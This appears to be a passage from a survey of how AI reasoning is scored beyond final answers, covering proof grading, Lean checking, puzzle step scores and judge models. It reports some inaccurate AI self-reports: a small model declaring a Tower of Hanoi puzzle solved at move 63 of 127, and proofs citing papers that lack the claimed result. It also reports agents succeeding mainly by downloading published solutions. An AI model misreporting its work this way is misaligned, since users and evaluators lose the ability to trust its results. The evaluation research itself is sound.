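| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.0 | 34.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 23.3 | 29.7 |
| GLM 5.2 | 20.7 | 32.0 |

The best total on the American olympiad a year earlier was 12.6, under more generous marking. The three weaker models still failed problem 3 in all 18 of their runs. Open-weight models have also caught up in some settings. In *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026), Kimi K3 earned full marks on the 2026 IMO when run in a similar system of repeated solving and checking.

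Research mathematics is harder to mark because the proofs are longer and only a few specialists can read them. The First Proof project, run by mathematicians, collects problems that researchers have solved but not yet published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports on four AI systems that attempted ten of these problems and produced 39 solutions. Marking only the final answers would have been of little use. Several problems give a statement and ask for its proof, so they have no final answer to mark. Another asks whether a certain geometric object is contractible (able to shrink continuously to a point), so a coin toss would be right half the time.

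Two or three expert referees read each solution without knowing which system had produced it. They then gave it one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or rejection. If a referee was unsure whether an error was minor or major, it counted as minor if a competent specialist could fix it without anyone needing to review the correction, and the solution passed.

Seven of the ten problems received a passing solution from at least one system, and one solution impressed the referees with an approach that the human authors hadn't used. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best system solved six or seven problems and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved four or five. The scores are ranges because some solutions were on the border between needing minor and major revisions.

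The failures looked much like the logical gaps in IneqMath. Abouzaid and colleagues report that solutions often treated routine parts in meticulous detail and passed over the hardest step, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" or to a paper that didn't contain the claimed result. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, which covers the project's first batch, describes errors buried in tedious calculations. A reader can easily miss such errors, so even expert marking has false positives.

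Experts also disagree. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reused the second batch to test automatic graders. It dropped one error-prone system and kept only the solutions on which the referees agreed, which were 16, or a little over half, of those remaining. Of these, 13 were flawed and 3 correct, but because of how they were selected, that ratio cannot be used to estimate how often the systems fail.

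The third batch, in October 2026, added a penalty for wasting the referees' time. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), an incorrect proof could score below zero, while a blank or an openly partial result scored zero. The scale ran from −1 to 1, and 0.5 or more counted as correct. If a wrong proof loses a full point and a correct one earns a point, submitting is worthwhile only when the proof is more likely right than wrong.

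*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, the best system in the second batch, got nine of ten problems correct, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Siege three and Humanize none. Siege declined to answer five problems, so it was right on three of the five it attempted, which a plain count of correct proofs does not show. These results can't be compared directly with the second batch because the problems and rules are new.

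### Ways to mark a proof

Olympiads mark proofs from 0 to 7. *PACE* (2026), which applies the scale to research problems, gives 1 or 2 for limited correct observations, 3 or 4 for a substantial result with an essential part missing, and 5 or 6 for a proof whose remaining gaps are small and repairable. Only a complete proof earns 7. Applied to three imaginary proofs with the same correct answer, the main schemes would give roughly these marks:

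| Scheme | Complete except for a small, repairable gap | Good plan, but a key step unproved | Answer inferred from a few tried values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 to 7 | 5–6 | 3–4 | 1–2 |
| Completion (Hasan and colleagues) | below 7 | 0 | 0 |
| First Proof, second batch | pass | fail | fail |
| AdvancedMathBench | valid | invalid | invalid |

The 0 to 7 scale gives all three proofs different scores, which is useful when few proofs are complete, as in early 2025. Its totals are harder to interpret, because 21 out of 42 could mean three complete proofs and three blank answers, or six proofs that each stop halfway and establish nothing.

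Hasan and colleagues avoid this by giving 7 only for a complete argument and 0 if any step the proof depends on is missing. However, GPT-5.6-Sol's total of 40 isn't a multiple of 7, so at least one of its proofs must have received a mark in between. A strict scheme suits users who need a theorem they can rely on, but it gives no credit for a good idea that a mathematician could finish.

AdvancedMathBench, from Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), separates fatal errors, which break the argument, from recoverable ones, such as a slip in notation or a detail that needs another sentence. Many earlier step scores stop at the first error. Kong and colleagues object that model-written proofs often contain a harmless slip early on and a fatal error later. A grader that stops at the slip may reject a good proof for a trivial reason, or reject a bad one without finding the fatal error. Kong and colleagues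 therefore have experts read each proof to the end, list the recoverable errors and mark the first fatal one.

The benchmark's 245 problems come from undergraduate and doctoral-level mathematics. A model trained on the experts' annotations reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if it judges the proof valid every time. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of catching a fatal error in one reading. It would then catch the error in at least one of eight independent readings 94% of the time. But if it also has a 5% chance of rejecting a correct proof in each reading, it would reject 34% of correct proofs. Both effects are smaller in practice because a model tends to repeat its mistakes across readings. Under this rule, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting scored 64.5% on the undergraduate problems and 48.9% on the doctoral ones, the best result of the 11 models tested.

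### Differences among correct proofs

Two valid proofs can still differ in how useful they are to a reader. ProofRank, which Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, compares models on 382 competition problems using five measures:

- **Conciseness:** how little a strong model can shorten the proof without changing the argument.
- **Computational ease:** how far the proof avoids heavy calculation.
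- **Cognitive simplicity:** how easy the argument is to follow.
- **Diversity:** how many different techniques a model uses over four attempts.
- **Adaptivity:** whether a model can produce a correct proof by a technique that the user requests.

ProofRank compares two models on a problem only if both gave a correct answer with a complete justification. The first four measures correlated with accuracy at only 0.2 to 0.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the fifth most accurate of the 13 main models, but its proofs were on average 3.5 times as long as necessary. Adaptivity correlated with accuracy at 0.89, as expected, because an attempt counts only if it is correct.

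A low correlation with accuracy shows that the measures contain information that accuracy lacks, but not that they measure reasoning. Petrov and colleagues say that adaptivity is the only measure on which everyone should prefer the same direction, since an expert may want a shorter proof than a student does. The other measures describe style, which users can partly change by asking. A strong request for brevity made proofs much more concise but lowered accuracy by a median of 10.9 points, because models began to skip necessary steps.

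The measures are also unreliable unless they are limited to correct proofs. When Petrov and colleagues included all solutions, the ratings of the five most accurate models fell in 18 of 20 comparisons with their earlier ratings. Step-3.5-Flash, which had an accuracy of 34.3%, rose sharply because its wrong solutions were often short and simple. A flawed proof can therefore score well for clarity or elegance because it leaves out the difficult part.

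### Proofs that a computer checks

Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people or models write mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language. Its core, the kernel, checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem is true as stated. A model can't pass by trying three values or appealing to standard arguments, so a mark of 1 or 0 is enough to record whether a proof is valid. The systems in *Humanize Olympiad Agents* have solved all 672 problems in PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, with proofs that Lean accepts.

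The grader still has to guard against loopholes, because Lean lets a user mark a missing proof with the word "sorry" or add an unproved assumption as an axiom. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) therefore runs each proof through two independent checkers.

Lean also can't check whether the formal statement matches the original question. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean gives 3 − 5 = 0, so a careless translation can turn a hard problem into an easy or meaningless one. Two AI reviewers checked each translation of the 200 research problems in OpenFrontiers. Even after repairs, 61 translations still drew a minor reservation from at least one reviewer. Someone must therefore still judge the statement, even though formal checking removes the need to judge the proof. SiliconANGLE (2026) makes the same point about a set of OpenAI proofs from August 2026 and adds that mathematicians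 must also decide whether a result matters.

Checking a proof in Lean doesn't measure partial progress either, since a formal proof with one small gap fails just as an empty file does. It also doesn't measure the ability to find good questions. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tested AI systems on 68 open problems and verified every solution formally, notes that choosing the right question is often the harder part of research. The solutions' effect on mathematics will also depend on people understanding the ideas in them.

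Finally, a valid proof may not be the model's own. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had only found existing papers that the keeper of the problem list didn't know about. To measure how much such retrieval can matter, Yao and colleagues gave seven AI agents 40 recently solved problems and gave credit only for correct Lean proofs. No agent solved more than seven without outside sources, while the best solved 27 with web access. Nearly all of the agents' successes with web access came after they had downloaded the published solution.

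## Logic puzzles: steps a program can check

Lean can check a proof without a human or a judge model, but someone still has to translate the question into a formal language and confirm the translation. Logic puzzles don't need this translation because their rules are already exact. A short program can generate puzzles, solve them and check every step of a model's solution against the rules. Researchers can also make a puzzle harder without changing the task, for example by adding a disk to the Tower of Hanoi. Puzzles cover a narrow range of reasoning, but a step score for them can be as objective as accuracy.

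### A case where accuracy held up

A story says that every cat is a carnivore, that every carnivore is not herbivorous and that Fae is a cat. Is it true or false that Fae is not herbivorous? Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, used questions of this kind to compare the answers of GPT-3 models with the steps behind them. Their benchmark, PrOntoQA, comes from a program that works in four stages:

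1. It generates an ontology, here a chain of 3 to 10 concepts in which each is a type of the next, as cats are a type of carnivore. Concepts can also have properties.
2. It picks a starting concept and builds a proof of one, three or five steps up the chain. Every step applies the same rule: if all cats are carnivores and Fae is a cat, then Fae is a carnivore.
3. It turns the chain into sentences with a simple grammar. Some stories use invented words such as "wumpus", so that the model can't rely on what it knows about cats.
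4. It asks whether the conclusion is true or false, and adds a distracting sentence about an unrelated concept.

Without the distracting sentence, the property in the question appeared in only one sentence of the story. A model could answer by checking whether that sentence contained the word "not", and the best model got almost every answer right.

To score the steps, a second program runs the grammar in reverse. It turns each sentence of the model's reasoning into a logical formula and checks whether the formula follows from the story and the earlier steps. A proof is correct if an unbroken chain of acceptable steps leads to the conclusion, so a stray invalid step elsewhere does no harm. The result depends on which steps are acceptable:

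| Model's next step after "Fae is a cat" | How it follows | Strict measure | Permissive measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fae is a carnivore | one use of the rule | accepted | accepted |
| Fae is not herbivorous | two uses, with a step left out | rejected | accepted |
| Every cat is not herbivorous | merges two general statements, which needs a further rule | rejected | accepted |
| Every carnivore is a cat | doesn't follow | rejected | rejected |

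Saparov and He ran 48 experiments of 400 questions each, varying the model, the type of concept, the length of the proof and the order of the sentences. Accuracy correlated best with the permissive measure and poorly with the strict one. They concluded that accuracy was an appropriate measure of reasoning on this task, and that the strict measure could underrate a model for leaving out steps, which people also do.

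A gap between accuracy and a step score can therefore come from a flaw in the step score. Some of the logical gaps that the IneqMath judges penalized may also have been such omissions. But the argument from PrOntoQA is partly circular, because Saparov and He also use the agreement with accuracy as evidence that the permissive measure is the right one. The correlation is also between averages over 400 questions, so it shows that conditions with more correct answers had more valid proofs, but not that each correct answer had one. A guess on a true-or-false question is right half the time, even without a valid proof. The models date from 2022, and the proofs use a single rule and at most five steps.

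A cruder step score, the share of valid steps, would have done worse than accuracy because it doesn't measure whether the steps help prove the conclusion. In the five-step stories with invented words, about 93% of the steps written by InstructGPT, the best model, were strictly valid. Yet in the harder sentence order only 54.5% of its proofs were correct, even by the permissive measure. Its most common first mistake was a valid step that wasn't part of the proof. If the story adds that carnivores are mammals, for example, the model may conclude that Fae is a mammal, which is true but doesn't help. The longer the model spent away from the correct path, the less likely it was to return.

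### The first wrong move

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another with the help of a third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the work. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a widely debated paper from Apple, used this and three other puzzles to test reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer:

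- **Checker Jumping:** n red and n blue checkers change places along a line by sliding and jumping, in (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is present.
- **Blocks World:** the model rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The model lists its moves and a simulator carries them out one by one. An answer counts as correct only if every move is legal and the last one reaches the goal. Shojaee and colleagues collected 25 answers at each puzzle size from each of several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. In every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Claude solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi almost every time, but the models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Near that size they also wrote less reasoning,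 although they had room for more. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lack generalizable reasoning beyond a certain complexity.

Accuracy can't distinguish between models or puzzles once every score is zero, so the researchers also recorded the position of the first wrong move. The first error typically came around move 100 of 1,023 with ten disks, and around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight. In River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, it came as early as move 4. The results weren't always in the expected order. Claude made more than 100 correct moves before its first error with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve, and at sizes where accuracy was zero, models without extended reasoning sometimes got further than those with it.

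*BeyondBench* (2025) describes a run in which a small model, Qwen3-4B, made 22 correct moves in a seven-disk puzzle and then tried an invalid one, putting disk 5 on top of disk 3. More invalid moves followed, and at move 63 the output stated that all the disks were in place, though the puzzle takes at least 127 moves to solve.

A collapse in accuracy doesn't by itself show a collapse in reasoning. Suppose that a model gets each move right with the same probability p, however large the puzzle. If its errors are independent, the formula p^L from the section on sums applies, with L now the number of moves:

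| Disks | Moves | Perfect answers if p = 0.99 | Perfect answers if p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A model that gets 1% of moves wrong would almost never solve the ten-disk puzzle, and it would make its first error at about move 100 on average, much as Shojaee and colleagues observed. The same error rate can't explain a failure at move 4 in River Crossing. It also fits the drop between ten and twelve disks poorly. Chance may account for some of that mismatch, because an average first error at move 100, measured over 25 answers, has a standard error of about 20 moves.

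### Impossible puzzles and long answers

A reply appeared the same month. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that Anthropic's model Claude Opus largely wrote, argues that the experiments had marked practical limits as reasoning failures. It makes three main points:

- River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people. The original study included such puzzles and gave models zero for failing to solve them.
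- Long Hanoi solutions can exceed the number of tokens a model may write. Some models said that they understood the pattern and would stop to keep the answer short.
- When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution instead of a list of moves, several models nearly always succeeded with 15 disks.

The objection about River Crossing is correct, and a finer score would not fix those results, because an unsolvable puzzle has no correct path against which to measure progress. The objection about length is weaker. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, a complete answer to the eight-disk Hanoi puzzle takes about 2,550 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. Lawsen concedes that the failures come well before the limit and suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. A model asked for a program that solves the Hanoi puzzle could recall one, because the recursive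 solution is a standard textbook exercise. Lawsen also ran too few trials for a firm result.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They used the position of the first error to answer the argument about length. A model that makes an illegal move at step 40 has gone wrong long before it runs out of output space. Accuracy alone couldn't have settled this point, because an illegal move and an unfinished list both score zero.

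They also tested whether random token choice caused the failures by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most likely next token. It then failed at eight disks, where it had previously solved 18.2% of the puzzles. This rules out random choice as the main cause, but small errors could still have accumulated, since a model can make mistakes without randomness.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, making ten attempts at each size. For the Hanoi puzzle, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached. The model still struggled from about eight disks, so the length of a single answer can't fully explain the failures. In River Crossing, it reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which can take 200 moves.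 The hardest puzzles had only four or five pairs and a boat for three. They are hard because few sequences of moves lead to a solution. The number of moves is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, and making 50 correct moves in one puzzle may be easier than making five in another.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also had two copies of the model solve the Hanoi puzzle together. The pair began to struggle at four disks. In most attempts they made no illegal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal. A score based on the position of the first illegal move would make such an attempt look flawless. The same problem arises with InstructGPT's valid but useless steps in PrOntoQA.

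### Many small errors or a few hard steps

The position of the first error means different things in different puzzles. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) estimated the chance of error at each step by giving models the best strategy and the current position and asking for one move at a time. In the Hanoi puzzle with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's chance of error was at most 8% on every step. In Checker Jumping, most steps had almost no errors, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time. The hard steps differed from model to model.

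Repeating each step and taking a vote removes occasional slips, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes most of the time. With voting, GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort solved every puzzle with 14 checkers on each side, none with 15 and 96% with 16. The first two results alone might have suggested that its reasoning collapses at 15. When Pushkin and Abbé let the model work out eight moves ahead wherever its answers disagreed, it solved every puzzle with 15 or 16 checkers on each side and 80% of those with 17.

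Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, explain sharp declines without assuming that reasoning breaks down. In their account, small inaccuracies in how a model attends to earlier tokens build up over a long task until they change a token of the answer. These inaccuracies are correlated, so the formula for independent errors fits the data badly. Their own formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number of directions in which an answer can plausibly go wrong. With two directions and a task of length c, it reduces to

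accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

If accuracy is 98% at length 50, this formula gives 62% at length 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. If errors were independent, accuracy would still be 85% at length 400. A constant level of noise can therefore produce a long plateau followed by a steep fall. The full formula matched the accuracy of three models on most of eight repetitive tasks but failed completely on one. A good fit with two adjustable numbers is only indirect evidence about what happens inside a model.

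Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested newer systems, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles and again found that accuracy often fell by more than 50% beyond a certain size. They argue that genuine reasoning should decline gradually, so an abrupt fall points to shallow pattern matching. But they also note that a constant chance of error per move leads to a sharp collapse in the Hanoi puzzle, which makes a sharp drop weaker evidence that a model isn't reasoning. Progress has also been uneven. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro succeed on its block-stacking tasks.

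Other step scores use more of the data than the position of the first error. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) defines step accuracy as the share of steps that correctly update the previous state, even if that state was already wrong. Correct steps after an early error therefore still count. The paper also defines horizon length as the step at which the chance of an error-free run falls below 50%. If errors are independent, that is step 69 for a model with 99% step accuracy and step 693 for one with 99.9%. Horizon length shows the practical value of a small improvement, whereas accuracy on a 1,023-move puzzle would stay near zero until step accuracy was well above 99%.

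Counting a response's steps does not show whether they are correct. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) tests procedures of up to 95 steps. Many responses appeared to carry out exactly the required number, but only 36.9% of those had every step correct.

### Turning a trace into a graph

Most reasoning traces lack the obvious order of a list of moves because they contain guesses, repetitions and checks. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) convert such traces into graphs. They gave models 21 kinds of grid puzzle, including Sudoku, and analysed the traces for one of them, Tents, in which the solver places tents next to trees.

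Each node of the graph is a claim, such as "row 3, column 4 contains a tent", and each arrow leads from one claim to another that the model derives from it. Pattern-matching rules and a language model extract the claims, and a program checks them against the puzzle's solution. The program skips claims about a half-finished grid, which are harder to verify. A second language model identifies the arrows, so the program only partly checks the steps. When Berdoz and colleagues examined 200 derivations by hand, 75.5% were fully correct, and most of the others lacked a premise.

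Their efficiency score measures how far the reasoning concentrates on a small set of claims. It starts with an equal amount of "flow" at every claim that depends on no other. Each claim passes its flow in equal parts to the claims derived from it, and the program adds up how much passes through each one. The entropy H of these totals is higher when the flow is more evenly spread. If the graph has N claims and the solution takes S claims to state, then

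efficiency = (log N − H)/(log N − log S).

Suppose a trace has 160 claims and the solution needs 20. If the flow is spread evenly over all 160, H equals log 160 and the efficiency is 0. If H equals log 80, as it would for an even spread over 80 claims, the efficiency is log 2/log 8, or one third. An even spread over 20 claims would give an efficiency of 1.

Berdoz and colleagues calculated the efficiency score for 85 traces from three open-weight models. Efficiency had a correlation of 0.33 with claim accuracy, the share of checked claims in a trace that are true. It had a correlation of 0.28 with how late the first false claim appeared, and almost none with the length of the trace (−0.05). All 85 traces had solved their puzzle, so differences in final-answer accuracy can't explain these correlations.

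The efficiency score varies among correct solutions, so it contains information that final-answer accuracy lacks. But claim accuracy correlated more strongly with the number of claims (−0.67) and the number of tokens (−0.58) than with efficiency. Berdoz and colleagues argue that these simpler measures mostly reflect how hard the puzzle is, whereas efficiency adjusts for the size of the graph. That is plausible, but claims and tokens are much easier to count, and for two of the three models the link between efficiency and claim accuracy could be due to chance.

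They also compared ten failed traces with 35 correct ones for puzzles of similar size:

| Average per trace | Correct | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims that are true | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Relative depth of the first false claim | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Efficiency | 0.127 | 0.055 |
| Number of claims | 168 | 256 |

On average, failed traces went wrong earlier than successful ones and had more detours, rather than just one late error. More than three quarters of the claims in failed traces were still true, so a high share of true claims didn't guarantee a correct answer. These differences are suggestive at best, because there were only ten failures, all on one kind of puzzle. The traces also may not show how the model reached its answer.

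### Proofs with very little notation

Another way to make steps checkable is to have the model write them in a formal language simple enough to explain in a short prompt. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) does this with ProofGrid, a set of 15 abstract logic tasks, and tests 24 models on it. The models write proofs, look for errors in proofs and restore missing parts. Arkoudas and Batzoglou exclude puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, whose solution repeats a fixed pattern, because they think such puzzles test bookkeeping more than reasoning.

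The checker accepts small departures from the required notation and reports the first substantive error, so a misplaced symbol lowers the score less than a false inference does. This more lenient marking showed that leading models often had a good plan for a proof but made mistakes carrying it out.

Proof scores separated some models much more clearly than accuracy on mathematics questions did:

| Model | MATH 500, final answers (%) | ProofGrid, basic proof writing (%) |
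|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.6 | 35 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 91.5 | 49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91 | 94 |

The comparison changes both the questions and the method of marking, so it can't show how much of the wider spread in scores comes from checking the steps. These models scored close to the maximum on MATH 500, and a harder test marked by final answers might have separated them too. A fairer test would score the same responses by final answer and by steps, as Saparov and He did.

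ProofGrid can also be used to check whether a model's judgements agree with one another. Suppose a model's proof infers "p" from "if p then q" and "q", which doesn't follow. Arkoudas and Batzoglou can take that inference out of the proof and ask the same model whether it is valid. They call the degree of agreement between a model's judgements the Epistemic Stability Index. Models often rejected inferences they had used in their own proofs, and even the strongest models did so. An error in a proof is therefore weak evidence that the model can't recognize the rule it broke, although the proof is still invalid.

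## Written reasoning scored by another model

A simple program can check a Tower of Hanoi move against the rules, but it can't tell whether one sentence follows from another. Most reasoning traces mix prose with equations, so researchers have a second model read and score them. This is cheap and works for any subject, but the score is only as accurate as the second model's judgment of the trace.

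### From a trace to a number

The simplest method is to prompt a general-purpose model. A prompt in *PRMBench* (2025), a benchmark for step scoring, instructs the judge model to give each step a validity score and a redundancy score, both between −1 and +1. A validity score of +1 means the step is completely correct, and −1 means it is completely incorrect. A redundancy score of +1 means the solution could do without the step, and −1 means it needs the step. The judge returns the scores in a fixed, machine-readable format.

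Researchers can also train a model to score reasoning steps. It is called a process reward model because developers use its scores as rewards when they train other models. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced ReasonEval, which starts from an existing language model and replaces the layer that predicts the next token with one that classifies steps. Its training data, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 steps from GPT-4's solutions to competition problems. People labelled each step as positive (correct and useful), neutral (correct but making no progress) or negative (incorrect).

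For each new step, ReasonEval gives a probability for each label. Validity is the positive and neutral probabilities added together, and redundancy is the neutral probability alone. With invented probabilities, the false positive from the pencil problem might score as follows:

| Step | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Validity | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are 12 boxes of 30 pencils | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
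| 12 × 30 = 350 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 350 − 45 = 315 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The validity of the whole solution is the lowest value, 0.07, and its redundancy is the highest, 0.85.

Taking the lowest value makes sense because one false step can break an argument, and this method detected flawed solutions better than averaging did. But it puts long solutions at a disadvantage, because every extra step is another chance for the scorer to fail a sound solution.

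### What ReasonEval found

Xia and colleagues tested ReasonEval on 159 solutions with correct final answers. 83 of these solutions contained a wrong step, which checking the final answer could not reveal. When a flawed solution and a sound one are picked at random, the largest version of ReasonEval gives the flawed one the lower validity score about 91% of the time. It also did better than a prompted GPT-4, especially at locating the error.

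Redundancy was much harder to detect. On a separate set of 300 solutions, the equivalent figure was only 63% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. Lee and Yu tested this weakness in *Valid ≠ Necessary* (2026) by adding over 20,000 true but useless steps to solutions of GSM8K problems. Some of these steps repeated or paraphrased an earlier step or split it into tiny parts, while others were circular or off-topic. Current step scorers, including ReasonEval, were poor at distinguishing the added steps from necessary ones.

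Xia and colleagues then used the validity score to estimate how often models reached correct answers through invalid steps. They sampled 100 solutions to each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Correct answers with an invalid step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| WizardMath 7B, v1.1 | 31.0 | 16.7 |
| Abel 7B, 002 | 30.0 | 22.8 |
| WizardMath 70B | 18.7 | 16.5 |
| Abel 13B | 15.2 | 29.8 |
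| Llama 2 70B, trained on PRM800K | 14.7 | 21.8 |

Two comparisons suggest that the step score adds information beyond accuracy. The top two models have similar accuracy but different false positive rates, and the two WizardMath models have similar false positive rates despite very different accuracy. The Llama result is less trustworthy because that model was trained to write solutions from the same collection that ReasonEval was trained to judge.

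The absolute rates also depend on the cut-off, which was a validity score of 0.25, below which a solution counted as invalid. People who checked samples from two models found false positive rates of 29.2% and 28.3%, close to ReasonEval's 29.8% and 31.3%. But Xia and colleagues had used those human checks to choose the cut-off, so the agreement isn't an independent test.

### Scoring only the confident traces

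Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, use a prompted judge, GPT-4o mini. It receives the question, the trace, the reference answer and a rubric, and rates the trace from 1 to 5 on four dimensions:

- **Faithfulness:** the reasoning has no contradictions, leaps or hidden shortcuts. The word more often means that a trace reflects how the model reached its answer, which this rating doesn't test.
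- **Coherence:** each step leads naturally to the next.
- **Utility:** the steps are correct and help to solve the problem.
- **Factuality:** the claims are true and don't go beyond the problem.

A program subtracts 1 from each rating, divides by 4 and averages the results. Ratings of 5, 4, 4 and 5 give 0.875, or 87.5 on a 100-point scale.

The judge rates only traces that pass a confidence filter. A model answers each question 16 times, and each trace's confidence is the average of the lowest 10% of its token probabilities. Most other tokens are predictable in any trace, so including them would make differences in confidence harder to see. The filter pools all of a model's traces on a benchmark and keeps the most confident 10%. The judge then rates a sample of 50 of these. Pathak and colleagues argue that these are the traces that matter in practice, because systems that generate several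 answers often deliver the most confident one.

The study tested nine open-weight models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on six benchmarks. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, two models tied at 63.6% accuracy but were 16.5 points apart on the filtered score. In 34 cases, two models were within five points of each other in accuracy on a benchmark, and in 28 of those cases the gap in filtered score was larger than the gap in accuracy.

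The result for the 34 cases is weaker than it seems because Pathak and colleagues selected cases where accuracy barely separated the models. Almost any other score, even a noisy one, would show larger gaps in most of them. Accuracy on a different test can also show a larger gap. For example, the two models that tied on MATH500 are 40 points apart on AQuA, a set of algebra questions.

The filter also accounts for the largest differences, as these averages over the six benchmarks show:

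| Model | Accuracy (%) | Reasoning score, all traces | Filtered score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.5 | 73.2 | 68.1 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 68.9 | 77.4 | 69.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B version | 68.2 | 77.1 | 88.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5B version | 42.9 | 63.1 | 79.9 |

Phi-4-Reasoning and the larger DeepSeek model score almost the same when all traces count, but they are 18.8 points apart after filtering by confidence. One of Phi-4-Reasoning's confident traces shows why. The model was asked how many pages a day someone reads if they finish a 249-page book in three days. It divided 249 by 3, got 83, and then repeated phrases about producing the final answer for about 8,600 characters. Repeated phrases are easy to predict, so they raise a trace's confidence and help it pass the filter. The judge then gives such traces low ratings. The repetition is a real defect, but it has more to do with failing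 to stop than with reasoning badly.

Filtering also changes which answers are compared. Across the nine models, the ranking by filtered score has a correlation of only 0.15 with the ranking by ordinary accuracy, but 0.53 with the ranking by accuracy on the same confident traces. These correlations, calculated from the published averages, suggest that filtered scores and ordinary accuracy disagree partly because they are measured on different traces.

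### Does the filtered score predict anything?

A model's filtered score on one benchmark correlated with its accuracy on another at 0.42 on average. Pathak and colleagues take this as evidence that the score reflects an ability that transfers between tasks. But the score predicts accuracy on other benchmarks no better than accuracy itself does. In their published results, accuracy on one benchmark correlates with accuracy on another at about 0.40 when models always output the most likely token, and at about 0.61 when they select tokens partly at random.

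The filtered score predicted whether choosing a model's most confident trace would give better-rated reasoning than choosing one at random. The correlation was 0.49, or 0.37 when a model from another company judged the outcome. Accuracy and the unfiltered score had no significant correlation with this improvement. Some of the filtered score's correlation is built in, because the score and the improvement both rise with the ratings of confident traces. The result supports using the filtered score to decide whether to trust a model's confidence, which is a narrower purpose than measuring reasoning.

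### Four ratings, perhaps two qualities

Across the 54 combinations of model and benchmark, faithfulness, coherence and utility correlated with one another at 0.90 to 0.98. Factuality correlated less strongly with the other three, at 0.35 to 0.61. Ranking the models by faithfulness alone gives nearly the same order as using all four dimensions. The rubric makes this overlap likely, since an unjustified leap lowers the faithfulness score and a missing link between steps lowers the coherence score. The judge also gives all four ratings in one reply, so a general impression could influence each of them. These correlations are between averages, and ratings of single traces may differ more, but the evidence suggests that the four ratings measure two qualities at most.

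Averaging the ratings can also hide a failure. The trace about the 249-page book got 2 for faithfulness, 1 for utility, 1 for coherence and 5 for factuality, which averages to 31 out of 100 even though two of the ratings are the lowest possible. Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026) propose a geometric mean, which is zero if any component is zero, in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*. They have a plan for testing their score but no results yet.

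To validate the judge, Pathak and colleagues had ten people rate 500 traces. The judge came within one point of the human rating 78% of the time, and the ratings correlated at 0.73. Two graders choosing numbers from 1 to 5 at random would be within one point of each other 52% of the time. Each trace had only one human rater, so the study doesn't show how well people agree with one another.

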